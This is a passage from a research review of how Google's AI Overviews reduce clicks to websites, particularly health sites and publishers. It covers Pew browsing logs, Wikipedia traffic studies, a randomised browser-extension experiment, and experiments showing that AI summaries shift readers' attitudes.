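The 1% matters especially for health agencies because government sites made up 6% of the links in AI Overviews but only 2% of ordinary results. Google can therefore cite a public health body often and still send it few readers.

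### What the regression adds

Google shows AI Overviews mostly on questions and longer queries, and people might click less after those searches anyway. Chapekis and colleagues tried to allow for this in 2026 with a mixed-effects logistic regression. The model estimates how the odds of a click change when an AI Overview is present, holding constant the query's length, whether it begins with a question word, and whether it contains both a noun and a verb. It also gives each panellist a separate baseline, because some people click far more than others. Someone one standard deviation above average had about five times the average person's odds of clicking.

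The logistic regression coefficient for an AI Overview is −0.68, which gives an odds ratio of e^−0.68, or 0.51. The odds of a click were therefore about half as high when an AI Overview was present. A 15% chance is odds of 0.15 to 0.85, or 0.176. Multiplying by 0.51 gives odds of 0.089, or a chance of about 8%. This drop from 15% to 8% is almost exactly the difference in the raw figures, so the wording of the queries explains very little of it.

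However, the halving applies to short keyword searches, because in the model, the effect also varies with the query. For a ten-word query, the odds ratio is about 0.61. If the query is also a question with a noun and a verb, the ratio is 0.79, though the estimates for questions and grammar are too imprecise to rely on. The gap therefore seems smaller for the full questions people often ask about their health.

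In a second model, an AI Overview raised the odds of ending the session by about 60%, but by only about 18% for searches phrased as questions. People who ask Google a question may have tended to read the answer and leave even before AI Overviews.

### How far to trust the logs

Pew collected the results pages in April, about one to six weeks after the searches, so some pages will have gained or lost an AI Overview by then. If the resulting misclassifications were random, they made the measured difference in clicking between searches with and without an Overview smaller than the true difference.

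The ranked links will have changed too. If someone clicked a page that had dropped out of the results by April, Pew counted the person as leaving Google for an unlisted site. Pew's click rates look low. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* cites an analysis by the research firm SparkToro in which up to 68% of US Google searches in early 2026 were zero-click. That leaves roughly a third with a click, far more than Pew's 15%. The two analyses define searches and clicks differently, and Pew's rate is per visit to a results page, which people often reload or return to. The ratio between Pew's two percentages is therefore more reliable than either percentage.

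Pew also counted only the first three sources in each AI Overview, so 1% is a minimum. The true figure is unlikely to be much higher, since people had to press a button to see the other sources. When a link appeared in both the AI Overview and the ranked results, Pew credited the click to the AI Overview, which pushes the figure up slightly. The measure of ending a session is looser still, because Pew counted a session as over if someone left the browser for five seconds, which might include stopping to answer a text message.

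A bigger limit is that Pew observed searches without controlling which ones got a summary. Someone who types the name of their bank wants to reach its website and will almost certainly click, and Google has little reason to summarise anything. The regression accounted for the number of words in a search but not its purpose. Searches like this would therefore exaggerate how much AI Overviews reduce clicking. Pew's raw figures imply a 47% drop in clicking, compared with 38% in a randomised field experiment that Xu and colleagues cite.

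Another objection, from the Pixel Envy blog post *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*, is that pages without an AI Overview may still contain a featured snippet or another box that answers the question. Pew compared AI Overviews with whatever else Google showed, so its figures can't be used to tell whether AI Overviews reduce clicks more than the older features did.

### Why people say they click

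People describe their own clicking very differently from what the records show. *Survey suggests readers still click on links after reading Google AI Overview* (Tobitt, 2025) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,000 US adults for the marketing agency NP Digital. Only 4.4% said they never click a website link after an AI Overview. Another 10.3% said they rarely do, 41.5% sometimes, 30.5% often and 13.3% every time.

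Most of these answers could be honest, because the survey reports shares of people and Pew reports shares of visits. Pew's panellists saw roughly 14 AI Overviews each in March 2025, and clicked a ranked result or a cited source on about 9% of visits to pages with an overview. If everyone clicked at that rate, a person who saw 14 a month would have a 73% chance of clicking at least once in one month and a 98% chance over three. Almost everyone could then truthfully say that they sometimes click, even though more than nine in ten visits ended without a click. In practice, some people click much less than average, so more than 2% would go three months without clicking.

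Memory probably widens the gap, because people remember opening and reading a website better than glancing at two sentences. The survey also asked about AI Overviews by name, so people will have left out any they mistook for featured snippets.

The higher answers are harder to reconcile with the logs. Even if "often" meant half the time and everyone who chose a lower answer never clicked, the average would be about 29%, three times the rate in the logs. People who say they click often may make few searches, but it is more likely that many of them overestimate how often they check. A third of the same respondents thought they were visiting fewer websites because of the summaries, while just over half had not noticed any change.

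### What happened to Wikipedia

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) estimates how much traffic websites have lost, which logs from one month can't show. It uses Wikipedia because the site publishes traffic for each article in each language. Google launched AI Overviews in the United States months before it introduced them in most other countries, so English articles were affected first.

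Their method, difference-in-differences, takes the change in traffic to English articles after the launch and subtracts the change for the same articles in languages whose readers did not yet have AI Overviews. A seasonal dip or a loss of interest in a topic should affect every language, so the subtraction removes it. The remainder is the estimated effect of AI Overviews. This works only if traffic in English and the other languages would have changed in parallel without AI Overviews.

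The first version of the paper, from February 2026, estimated the loss at about 15%. It compared 52,262 English articles with versions in Hindi, Indonesian, Japanese and Portuguese. Average daily views fell from 1,458 to 1,216 for the English articles, a loss of 242, and from about 153 to 133 for the others, a loss of around 21. The difference between the two losses, 221 views, is 15% of the English starting figure.

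But the English articles had almost ten times as many readers, so the same percentage fall would mean losing almost ten times as many views. The percentage falls were much closer, at 17% for English and 14% for the other languages. The paper's own check with a proportional model gave a loss of only 3.5%.

The revised version uses a proportional model throughout and counts only visits that came from search engines. It compares about half a million English articles with their German or French versions between December 2023 and December 2024, before Google brought AI Overviews to the European Union in March 2025. The estimated loss is 5.5% against German and 4.8% against French. Southern (2026), in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic*, had already reported the figure of about 5% in September, but Xu and colleagues cite the older 15%, which will probably keep circulating.

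The 5% estimate could be too low or too high. English Wikipedia has readers all over the world, many of whom did not have AI Overviews for some or all of the period, which dilutes the effect. Chatbots could instead inflate the estimate. Researchers at King's College London found that Wikipedia use grew more slowly in languages where ChatGPT was available. If English speakers took up chatbots faster than German or French speakers during 2024, the comparison would count some visits lost to chatbots as lost to AI Overviews.

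Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan checked whether the languages were already drifting apart before the launch. They found no steady decline in English, and no drop when they tested March as a false start date for AI Overviews, though there were some fluctuations from month to month. The result holds if each monthly drift after the launch was up to 40% as large as the biggest one before it for German, or 35% for French. If the drifts were larger and all ran in the same direction, the true effect could be zero. They consider the result robust because the drift would have to continue for eight months.

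A 5% loss is compatible with Pew's much larger difference. If AI Overviews appeared on 15% of the searches that lead to Wikipedia and removed a third of the clicks from those, total visits would fall by 5%. The estimate covers only 2024, when the summaries were less common than they are now. *Wikipedia Traffic Drops 8% Year-on-year as AI Dominates Search* (Greenberg) reports a more recent but cruder measure, Wikipedia's own count of its human visitors. That count has no comparison group, so the drop could also reflect other reasons people might visit less.

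### What publishers report

Publishers report much larger losses. Xu and colleagues cite a survey by Digital Content Next, an American trade body. *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for newsrooms. *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%* (Southern, 2026) gives that media company's figure, and Press Gazette gives the one for the magazine publisher People Inc. *Current top 10 US news sites lost 32% of traffic* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) includes CNN's figure.

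| Whose traffic | What they counted | Period | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Content Next members | Google referrals, median | Eight weeks in mid-2025, against a year earlier | −10% |
| Hundreds of publishers (Chartbeat) | Google referrals | July 2025 to July 2026 | −40% |
| Ziff Davis | Unpaid Google referrals | Reported November 2026 | about −37% |
| People Inc | Traffic from Google | Two years to May 2026 | −63% |
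| CNN | Unpaid search visits | July 2024 to July 2026 | −61% |

Chartbeat's figure is the most useful because it covers hundreds of sites and does not depend on which publishers chose to complain. The fall in referrals was twice as steep as in the previous year. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) reports earlier Chartbeat data in which the smallest sites had lost the most. Jim VandeHei, who runs Axios, goes too far when he writes that Google has "basically stopped sending people to websites" (VandeHei (2026), in *Publishers are losing Google traffic as AI answers replace links*), since Chartbeat's publishers still had 60% of the referrals they had received a year earlier.

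None of these figures isolates the effect of AI Overviews, because traffic also changes when Google adjusts its rankings, people move to chatbots and social media, or interest in the news rises and falls. The CNN comparison starts in July 2024, the month of an assassination attempt on Donald Trump and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race, so some decline was inevitable. Press Gazette reports that Google also doesn't show AI Overviews for breaking news, so news sites are a poor guide to their effect. Visits from AI tools do not make up for the losses, since they accounted for 0.4% of visits to the 50 largest US news sites.

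Publishers also have reasons to choose striking numbers. DMG Media, which owns the *Daily Mail*, told the CMA that click-through fell by "as much as 89%" (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*). This is the worst case, so it gives little indication of the average.

Commercial trackers disagree about whether the decline is continuing. Ahrefs' *Google's AI Overviews Now Cost Websites 58% of Their Clicks* (2026) puts the top-ranked page's loss of clicks at 58%, up from 34.5% eight months earlier. Seer Interactive (2026) found that click-through stopped falling in January and February 2026. Both firms sell marketing services, and both sets of data predate the sharp increase in AI Overviews that autumn.

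### Health sites

Blood Cancer UK has published some of the most detailed figures on views of health web pages. McPhee (2026), in *Charity websites hit by rollout of Google AI answers*, reports that views of its leukaemia page fell by 53%, its myeloma page by 32% and its lymphoma page by 28%. Views of its page on MGUS, a condition that can develop into myeloma, fell by 45%. The smallest fall was 17%, on its page about a group of rarer blood cancers.

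Traffic to the charity's general information hub stayed fairly steady, and its online community became more active. Kate Keightley, an associate director, argues that the losses are concentrated in the narrow, factual searches that AI Overviews answer. The hub's steady traffic supports her argument, because a general loss of interest in the charity should have affected the hub too. But people may reach the hub by other routes, such as searching for the charity by name. The figures are also page views from all sources, so they don't show how many visits from Google disappeared.

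When McPhee searched for "what to do when I get blood cancer", Google produced a 270-word summary that took much of its information from Blood Cancer UK, whose main link was far down the page. Mind, the Mental Health Foundation and The Brain Tumour Charity also told her that their traffic had fallen significantly over the previous year.

The digital agency Torchbox found a similar pattern among its health charity clients between April 2024 and June 2025. Their pages appeared in Google's results more often, but people clicked on them less. A drop in searches for health information would not explain both changes. The pattern doesn't prove that AI Overviews were responsible, because the charities' pages could have been appearing lower in the results or for less relevant searches.

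NonProfit PRO's *Charity Site Traffic Growth Slows by 2.5% as AI Search Rolls Out* reports more reassuring figures from the marketing agency Tank, which analysed 800 organisations. Unpaid search traffic to charity websites still grew by 12.5% in the year to 2025, compared with 15% the year before. Charities as a whole may have avoided the losses that health charities suffered, since few people ask Google factual questions about, for example, an animal shelter. Tank's data also stop well before the summer of 2026.

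### Google's reply

Google disputes both Pew's study and the publishers' account. Pixel Envy's *The Unknown Effect of Google A.I. Overviews on Search Traffic* quotes Google as saying that Pew used a "flawed methodology" and a "skewed queryset". Google did not explain what the flaws were. The complaint about skewed searches is surprising, because Pew used all of its panellists' Google searches and had recruited the panellists to represent the adult population.

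Google's fullest response came from its head of search, Reid (2025), in *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*. She wrote that total unpaid clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year, and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits where people don't quickly return to the results. She accepted that people may not click after a simple question, and that traffic was moving from some sites to others, including forums, videos and podcasts. Hutchinson (2026) reported in *Google looks to ease publisher concerns over the impact of AI Overviews* that Google was still trying to reassure publishers in June 2026.

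Reid's claim about total clicks could be true even if Pew is right. If people made 25% more searches and the share that led to a click fell by a fifth, total clicks would stay the same. A leukaemia charity could still lose visits if the additional clicks went to Reddit and YouTube. Reid's comparison also lacks a year without AI Overviews. As Search Engine Roundtable pointed out, they had been running in the United States for more than a year when she wrote.

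"Quality clicks" are a doubtful measure for health information. Someone who opens a hospital page, finds the maximum dose of a painkiller and goes straight back to Google has had a useful visit, but Google would not count it as a quality click. The average quality of clicks can also rise because people stop making short visits, even if no site gains a reader.

Google gave no figures for these claims, and Search Engine Land's *Google says AI is boosting Search. Yes, but…* notes that Google did not say how many searches now end without a visit to a site. To test the claims, outsiders would need monthly counts of searches and outbound clicks going back to before May 2024. Google would have to break the counts down by country, topic and whether an AI Overview appeared, and separate out clicks to its own sites, such as YouTube. For health, the counts should also show which kinds of site gained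 and lost visits. Search Console, Google's free tool for website owners, now has a report on AI features, but the comparison Ziff Davis pointed to concerns impressions, which count how often Google showed a link, whether or not anyone followed it. Even complete counts would leave some doubt about what caused any change in clicks, but Google could remove most of that doubt by withholding AI Overviews from a random group of users and publishing how often each group clicked.

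## A field experiment that removed AI summaries

A browser extension can hide AI Overviews as the results page loads, so researchers can withhold them from a random group of people without Google's help. In *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, Agarwal and Sen (2026) did this with 1,065 people in the United States in January and February 2026. The 38% figure that Xu and colleagues cite comes from the paper's April draft.

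### How the experiment worked

Agarwal and Sen recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They accepted only those who searched mainly with Google, browsed only with Chrome, and used their desktop computer for more than filling in surveys. They then used the extension to check the previous 20 days of browsing, and excluded anyone with fewer than ten visits to Google, 25 different websites or ten active days. PPC Land reports that 3,710 people started the screening survey, so fewer than three in ten reached the experiment. The researchers also removed 19 people who turned out to work as raters of Google's search results.

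The experiment randomly assigned participants to three groups. The 396 people in the control group saw Google as usual. The extension hid AI Overviews from another 374 and sent the remaining 295 to AI Mode whenever they searched.

For the second group, the extension deleted each AI Overview and moved the rest of the page up to close the gap. Pages loaded in an average of 2.02 seconds, compared with 1.97 in the control group, so the delay was too small to reveal the change. The extension logged everyone's searches and clicks for two weeks. People who kept it installed received a bonus on the sixteenth day and then answered a final survey.

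### Searches that act as a placebo

Searches where Google shows no AI Overview serve as a check, because the extension has nothing to remove and both groups see an ordinary results page. If the second group clicked more on these searches too, the missing summaries couldn't be the reason. That group might, by chance, have included more people who click a lot, or the extension might have affected their behaviour in some other way.

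Even when the extension hid an AI Overview, it recorded that Google had produced one, so Agarwal and Sen could sort searches the same way for both groups. Google produced one for 43% of the control group's searches and 41% of the other group's, or about 42% of the 70,132 searches overall.

| Average per search | Summaries shown | Summaries hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Google produced an AI Overview** | | |
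| Clicks to outside websites | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks on advertisements | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| **Google produced none (placebo)** | | |
| Clicks to outside websites | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Searches with no such click | 50% | 47% |
| Clicks on advertisements | 0.05 | 0.06 |

Where Google produced an AI Overview, people who saw it made 38% fewer clicks to outside websites, and their share of zero-click searches was a third higher. On the placebo searches, the groups differed by only 0.03, which chance could easily explain. Even if that difference were real, subtracting it would still leave about 35% fewer clicks.

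The experiment addresses the main weakness of Pew's records because it randomly assigned who saw the summaries, and both groups did the same kinds of search.

The clicks in the first row include those on the sources that an AI Overview cites. Radsch (2026) reports in *No Cure Without Evidence?* that these made up about 7% of outbound clicks when a summary appeared. That works out at roughly one such click for every 40 summaries.

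Two of the "no change" results are less certain than they look. People clicked so few advertisements that the experiment could easily have missed a modest change. The control group averaged 98 searches in two weeks, and the group without AI summaries averaged five fewer, with a standard error of 8.6, so the data are compatible with anything from about 22 fewer searches to 12 more. Google says AI is leading people to search more. The experiment found no clear sign of this, but it can't rule out an increase of a tenth or even a fifth.

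### Where the summary sits, and who clicks less

The whole effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 80% of them. There, summaries reduced clicks from 0.60 to 0.32 per search, and the first-ranked result lost about half of its clicks. When the summary was lower down, people clicked 0.68 times per search with it and 0.69 times without it.

People clicked about as often on searches where the summary appeared lower on the page as on searches with no summary. This doesn't show that Google could give websites their traffic back by moving the summaries down, because Google chose the positions and probably puts a summary lower when people are likely to want a website anyway. An extension that moved summaries up and down at random could settle the question.

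AI summaries reduced clicks to websites by about 0.32 per search among people over 37, compared with 0.18 among younger people. The reduction was also larger among people who felt comfortable using AI tools. Agarwal and Sen suggest that older people and those comfortable with AI tools rely more on the summaries. However, Agarwal and Sen tested five characteristics, and these two differences only just passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, so they need confirming.

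People's stated trust in AI made no clear difference to how summaries affected their clicking. Those who rated their trust in AI-generated information at 3 or below out of 5 made 0.19 fewer clicks per search when a summary appeared. So the wariness people express in surveys doesn't stop a summary from changing what they do. Some may not have realised the text came from AI, while others may have recognised it and decided it was good enough for the question.

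### The effect on all searches

The 38% applies only to searches that produce a summary. To estimate the effect on total traffic, the other searches have to be included, at the control group's rate of 0.63 clicks:

- With summaries: 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.525 clicks per search
- Without summaries: 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.622 clicks per search

The difference is 0.097, so AI Overviews reduced total clicks to outside websites by roughly 15%. Among people who stayed for the full two weeks, the control group made about 51 outbound clicks each and the group without summaries made 60, a similar gap of 14.5%. Comparing the two groups' raw averages for all searches gives 19%, because it also includes the small gap on the placebo searches.

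The overall loss depends on how often the summaries appear. If they appeared on 80% of searches, as trackers reported in October 2026, the same calculation would give a loss of about 30%. That is probably too high, because much of the recent growth in summaries has been in searches for brands and products. In a later version of the paper, AI Overviews reduced clicks to websites by 0.26 per informational search, but had no measurable effect when people wanted a particular site or were ready to buy something.

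Most health questions are informational, and nearly all of them now seem to trigger a summary. A site that depends on such questions could lose far more than 15% of its visits from Google, perhaps close to 38%. This is an inference, because Agarwal and Sen don't report results for health separately.

### Nobody missed the summaries

In the final survey, Agarwal and Sen asked people whether they had noticed any change to their search pages. More than 95% of both groups said no or weren't sure. The researchers read the written comments of those who were unsure and found nobody who had worked out what the extension did. Radsch, who discussed the paper with Sen at a webinar, reports that only one participant thought the study was about AI Overviews.

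The average person in the second group went without nearly 40 summaries in two weeks, or almost three a day. People evidently don't miss AI summaries when they disappear, but this is little evidence of whether they recognise one when they see it. Google showed the control group no summary on 57% of searches, so a page without one looked normal. Someone who knows what an AI Overview is could go two weeks without seeing one and assume that Google had none to offer. Someone who had always taken the box for a featured snippet might not miss it either. Both would give the same survey answer, that they had noticed no change.

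The extension recorded how many AI Overviews each person in the control group got in their searches. If the survey had asked these people how often they had seen AI-written text on Google, the researchers could have compared each answer with the record. That would have been the first direct check on survey figures for noticing AI summaries, though it wouldn't have shown whether people could pick out the AI text on a page.

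People were also equally satisfied with and without the summaries. Both groups gave Google about 4 out of 5 for overall satisfaction, the quality of its information and how easy it was to find things. In an interview with Seufert in *Quantifying the impact of AI Overviews on outbound clicks*, Agarwal suggested that people pay attention to whatever is at the top of the page, so they read the summary if it is there and are just as happy to open a link if it isn't.

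Radsch's headline that AI Overviews "Give Users Nothing" is stronger than these ratings can support. Agarwal told Seufert that a summary might make each search slightly more convenient without people remembering it two weeks later. Agarwal and Sen (2026) listed time spent on the results page as a main outcome in *AI Summaries and Online Search Behavior*, the plan they registered before the experiment began. That measure could help show whether summaries save time, but the April draft doesn't report it.

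Satisfaction is also a poor measure of whether people found the right answer. Someone who reads a wrong dose in a summary may be as satisfied as someone who finds the correct one on a hospital's website. The experiment didn't test what people learned, so it can't show whether removing the summaries left them better or worse informed.

### The people sent to AI Mode

The third group clicked on outside websites even less, 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for the control group across all searches. The true gap may be larger, because Agarwal and Sen counted each AI Mode conversation as one search, however many questions it contained.

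But many people in this group dropped out. Some uninstalled the extension, and others added a second one that forced Google to show a plain list of links. The people who stayed may have been those happy to read an answer and leave, which would exaggerate the fall in clicks. Agarwal and Sen therefore treat these results as exploratory.

Even the people who stayed gave AI Mode only about 3 out of 5 for satisfaction and quality, and those who left would presumably have scored it lower. These low scores show that the survey could detect a large change in people's experience, so the matching scores in the other two groups are unlikely to mean that people gave Google a 4 whatever they saw.

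### How far the results apply

The participants were regular desktop users, with an average age of 38, who were paid to let researchers record their browsing. The experiment did not include people who seldom search or who search only on a phone. Radsch expects the loss of clicks to be greater on phones, which is plausible because a summary fills more of a small screen, but this experiment can't confirm it.

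Agarwal and Sen planned to recruit 1,500 people and ended up with 1,065. The shortfall matters little for the main result, because they had calculated that about 125 people per group would be enough to detect a five-percentage-point change in clicking. It matters more for comparisons between older and younger people or between types of search.

The experiment also lasted only two weeks. Sen told Seufert that people might learn to scroll past the summaries, which would shrink the effect, or that Google might make search more like AI Mode, which would increase it. The experiment took place before Google added more links to the summaries in May 2026. If those links attract more clicks, the loss may now be smaller.

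### The revised version

The April draft was marked as preliminary, but the main results hardly changed when Agarwal and Sen revised it in June. *The Impact of Google AI Overviews on Publisher Traffic and User Experience* (Agarwal, 2026), the revised version, reports a 39.8% reduction in clicks, compared with 38% in the draft. It uses 68,089 searches and finds 0.37 clicks per search with a summary and 0.62 without.

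The revision also reports that the researchers swapped the groups after the first two weeks, by which time about 60% of participants had kept the extension. People who began seeing summaries clicked less, and people who stopped seeing them clicked more, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google AI Overviews Study Finds Lost Clicks Weren't Lower Quality*. Because the same people changed their behaviour when their pages changed, the original result is very unlikely to have come from chance differences between the groups.

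The other main addition is a test of Google's claim that AI Overviews mostly remove low-quality clicks. Whether or not people saw summaries, about 18% of their visits to websites ended within ten seconds, and roughly four in ten clicks led back to the results page. Time spent on the site didn't differ measurably either. An AI Overview would have prevented about 40% of the clicks in the group without summaries. If those clicks had been twice as likely as the rest to end within ten seconds, about 25% of that group's visits would have been that short, and the difference would probably have been detectable in a sample of this size.

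Sen is more cautious than some of the coverage. He told Seufert that Google might be measuring something the extension can't detect, such as purchases, and that clicks on the sources inside AI Overviews were too few to analyse separately.

### A second experiment

Wang, Gleason and colleagues published a similar experiment in August 2026, with 1,100 participants who used Google in their everyday browsing. Lazuk (2026), in *Examining New Research, "AI in Search Reduces Publisher Referrals"*, reports that removing both AI Overviews and AI Mode raised the share of searches that led to an outside website by 8.8 percentage points. This is close to the 10-point difference that Agarwal and Sen, working separately, reported in their April draft, where 50% of all searches led to a click without summaries and 40% did with them. Liu (2026), in *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay*, puts the reduction in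 clicks at about 40% in both experiments for searches where a summary appears.

The results for AI Mode differ more. Wang and colleagues found that it lowered the share of searches with a click by 18.8 points, while Agarwal and Sen found a drop of 10 points. Dobler (2026), in *Studie*, notes that the AI Mode condition in the newer experiment lasted only one week. Differences in who dropped out or what counted as a search could also explain the gap. People disliked AI Mode in both experiments, and in the newer one they also became more likely to use rival search engines.

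A company that runs its own search engine can run this kind of experiment on a much larger scale. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes an experiment in which *The Washington Post* randomly showed some of 37,561 readers an AI answer above the results of its own site search in late 2024. The results don't apply to Google, because searching one newspaper is too different. Agarwal told Seufert that Google must already have run a test of this kind internally.

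### Comparison with the observational estimates

The experiments suggest that the 47% drop in clicking in Pew's raw figures is only slightly larger than the true effect. However, the samples and dates differ, so the closeness may be partly luck. Ahrefs' estimates for the top-ranked page were 34.5% and later 58%. The experiment's figure for the first result under a summary at the top of the page was between these, at about 48%.

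Seer Interactive's data are harder to reconcile with the experiment. PPC Land reports that between June 2024 and September 2025, click-through on searches with AI Overviews fell by 61% for ordinary results and 68% for advertisements. The experiment found no change in clicks on advertisements when summaries were removed, so something else probably reduced clicks on the advertisements of Seer's clients, and it may have affected their ordinary results too.

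The estimated loss of about 5% for Wikipedia is lower than the experiment's 15% for all websites, but the Wikipedia study covers 2024, when summaries were much less common.

The experiment also suggests that AI Overviews explain only part of what publishers have lost. According to Similarweb, the share of US searches with a summary rose from about 15% to 43% in the year to July 2026. If each summary reduced clicks to websites by 0.23, as in the April draft, that growth would have cut total clicks by about 11%. Chartbeat's publishers lost 40% of their Google referrals over the same year. They may depend more than most sites on the informational searches where summaries reduce clicks the most, but other causes probably account for much of the difference.

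## Experiments with mock results pages and with labels

Browsing records and browser extensions show what people click, but not what they believe afterwards. To measure beliefs, researchers build a mock results page, randomly change one part of it and question the people who read it. In experiments on labels, everyone reads the same text, but researchers tell only some of them that AI wrote it.

### Same results, opposite summaries

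Xu, Dash and colleagues ran their experiment mainly to find out whether an AI summary changes people's minds about a health topic. Each page showed 12 invented results for a question such as "what should I know about raw milk?" Four described benefits, four described harms and four were neutral. The other topics were fluoridated water, artificial sweeteners and genetically modified food.

OpenAI's language model GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the headlines and snippets of those 12 results, with instructions to cover either the benefits or the harms. The summaries therefore added no new information to the page. One version described raw milk's possible protection against asthma in children, but the headlines below it were about the dangers of *E. coli* and kidney failure.

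People then rated their attitude to the product or practice, how likely they were to consume it, and a related policy. The table gives average scores on a scale from 1 to 6. The figures in brackets are Cohen's d, which is the difference from the group without a summary divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much people's scores vary).

| | Summary of benefits | No summary | Summary of harms |
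|---|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 3.81 (0.25) | 3.43 | 3.05 (−0.27) |
| Intention | 3.59 (0.09) | 3.45 | 3.10 (−0.21) |
| Policy | 2.25 (0.04) | 2.18 | 1.84 (−0.23) |

People who read a summary about benefits saw the same 12 results as people who read one about harms, but their attitudes differed by 0.76 points, or about half a standard deviation. Each group's attitudes differed only slightly from those of people who saw no summary. A d of 0.25 means that about 60% of those who read about benefits were more favourable than the average person who saw only links, compared with 50% if the summary had no effect.

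The paper concludes that the summaries changed attitudes, intentions and policy support, but the evidence is weaker for the last two. The conclusion rests on a joint test of whether the two kinds of summary, taken together, had any effect, and the researchers chose this test after registering their plan. Compared with no summary, summaries of harms changed all three measures, but summaries of benefits clearly changed only attitudes. The difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance, so this doesn't prove that summaries of harms are more persuasive.

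The policy scores are also puzzling. Xu, Dash and colleagues describe them as support for restrictions, such as limits on selling raw milk. A summary of harms should increase that support, but the scores fell, so the researchers presumably reversed the scale.

Influence can be helpful, as when a summary puts someone off raw milk by describing the infections it can carry. The concern is that the summary of benefits also influenced people, even though the evidence against it was on the same page.

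### Position, familiarity and trust

Putting the summary at the top of the page strengthened its effect on attitudes. People who read a summary about harms had an average attitude score of 2.92 when it was at the top and 3.17 when it was halfway down. For summaries about benefits, the averages were 3.89 and 3.74, a difference that was not significant on its own. Position made no clear difference to intentions or policy views.

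A summary in the middle of the page still shifted attitudes by roughly 0.3 points. Moving summaries further down the page might therefore not protect readers from a misleading answer, even if it reduced the loss of clicks that Agarwal and Sen measured.

People who knew less about a topic were more easily swayed by summaries of benefits. This matters for health because people often search for a condition or drug they have just heard of.

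The effects also depended on trust in AI, but not consistently. Summaries of benefits clearly affected attitudes only among people who rated their trust in AI above about 3.4 out of 6. Summaries of harms changed attitudes by a similar amount regardless of trust, but had more effect on the intentions and policy views of people who trusted AI. Distrust therefore seems to give some protection. However, the researchers measured trust after people had seen the page, so finding a summary convincing could have raised their trust in AI.

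The experiment could also have shown whether a summary influences people who don't realise it is there, but the paper doesn't report separate results for the 387 people who were wrong about whether their page had one. When Xu, Dash and colleagues left these people out, the results followed the same pattern, and the share of the variation in attitudes that the summaries explained rose slightly, from 5.2% to 5.9%. This hints that the summaries had influenced the excluded people less. Even with separate results, people who miss a summary may differ from those who notice it in other ways, such as how carefully they read.

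### Influence that people underestimate

In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) looked more directly at whether people know what has influenced them. They ran an experiment on the AI summaries of customer reviews that Amazon shows on its product pages, asking 278 Americans to consider buying four products for a friend: a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags.

People first read the seller's description and rated the product from 1 to 5. They then read either the AI summary or four customer reviews and rated the product again, before reading the other and giving a final rating. The researchers rewrote Amazon's real summaries to make a positive and a negative version of each, covering the same features. They measured a source's influence as the change in rating right after people read it.

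On average, the AI summary moved people's opinion of a product by 0.64 points in the direction of the summary. It had much more influence when people read it before the reviews. According to the published model, a negative summary lowered ratings by about 1.5 points when read before the reviews and 0.6 points when read after them. A positive summary raised ratings by only about 0.3 points when read before and 0.15 when read after, perhaps because the seller's description had already made a good impression. The reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. When the summary and the reviews disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

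For each product, people ranked the description, the AI summary and the reviews by how much they had helped. They ranked the summary above the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it changed their rating more than the reviews did in 27–28% of cases. One participant wrote, "I listen to people over AI." Wang, Goyal and colleagues conclude that people often rely on AI summaries without recognising it.

The true gap may be different. The paper also reports that for intentions to buy, people correctly identified the stronger influence in 67.4% of cases, overrated the AI summary in 4.8% and underrated it in 27.8%. If these percentages all cover the same cases, the AI summary must have been the stronger influence in nearly 39% of them. The researchers may have handled ties differently in the two calculations. Either way, people underrated the summary more often than they overrated it.

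A bigger problem is the measure's bias towards whatever people read first. Suppose a man gives a camera 4 out of 5, then lowers his rating to 2 after reading a negative AI summary. He then reads several angry reviews and leaves it at 2. The measure attributes the whole drop to the summary, but the reviews might have lowered his rating just as far if he had read them first. If he said the reviews had helped him more, he would be counted as underestimating AI, although he could be right.

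The researchers also asked people what had helped, which is not quite the same as what had changed their minds. Because people nearly always ranked the reviews higher, most of their mistakes were bound to involve giving AI too little credit. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis and describe it as exploratory. It makes unrecognised influence plausible but can't show how common it is, especially on a page of health results.

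### Why distrust may not protect people

Someone who distrusts AI can discount a claim only if they know it came from AI, realise that the claim is affecting their judgment, and correct for the effect.

Even people who recognise an AI summary can miss its effect on them. Suppose a woman searches for artificial sweeteners, reads an AI summary about cancer and heart disease, and decides to ignore it because AI makes mistakes. With those diseases now in mind, she looks through the links, opens an article about cancer and passes over one about tooth decay. Later she says, truthfully, that she got her information from the article. Her distrust kept her from accepting the summary's claims, but reading them still influenced which question she investigated.

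Anchoring, the tendency to give too much weight to the first information we receive, could work this way. Xu, Dash and colleagues use anchoring to explain why position matters, as do Wang, Goyal and colleagues. Neither experiment tested what people looked for after reading a summary, so the example is only a possible explanation.

If this is right, warning people that AI can be wrong won't be enough, because many already think so. Wang, Goyal and colleagues suggest showing people how far a summary has changed their judgment. That is easy in an experiment that records people's opinions before and after they read the summary, but a search engine has no record of what someone believed before they searched.

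### Two studies that found no clear effect

Researchers at HEC Montréal found that AI Overviews made no significant difference to clicks on the ordinary results. In *Generative AI Summaries Do Not Increase User Engagement*, Rolon-merette, Yuzan Guo and colleagues (2025) report that people looked more at the AI-generated summaries, but the summaries didn't change how satisfying or relevant they found the results. The team adds in Stuff that each participant searched both for information and for a product to buy.

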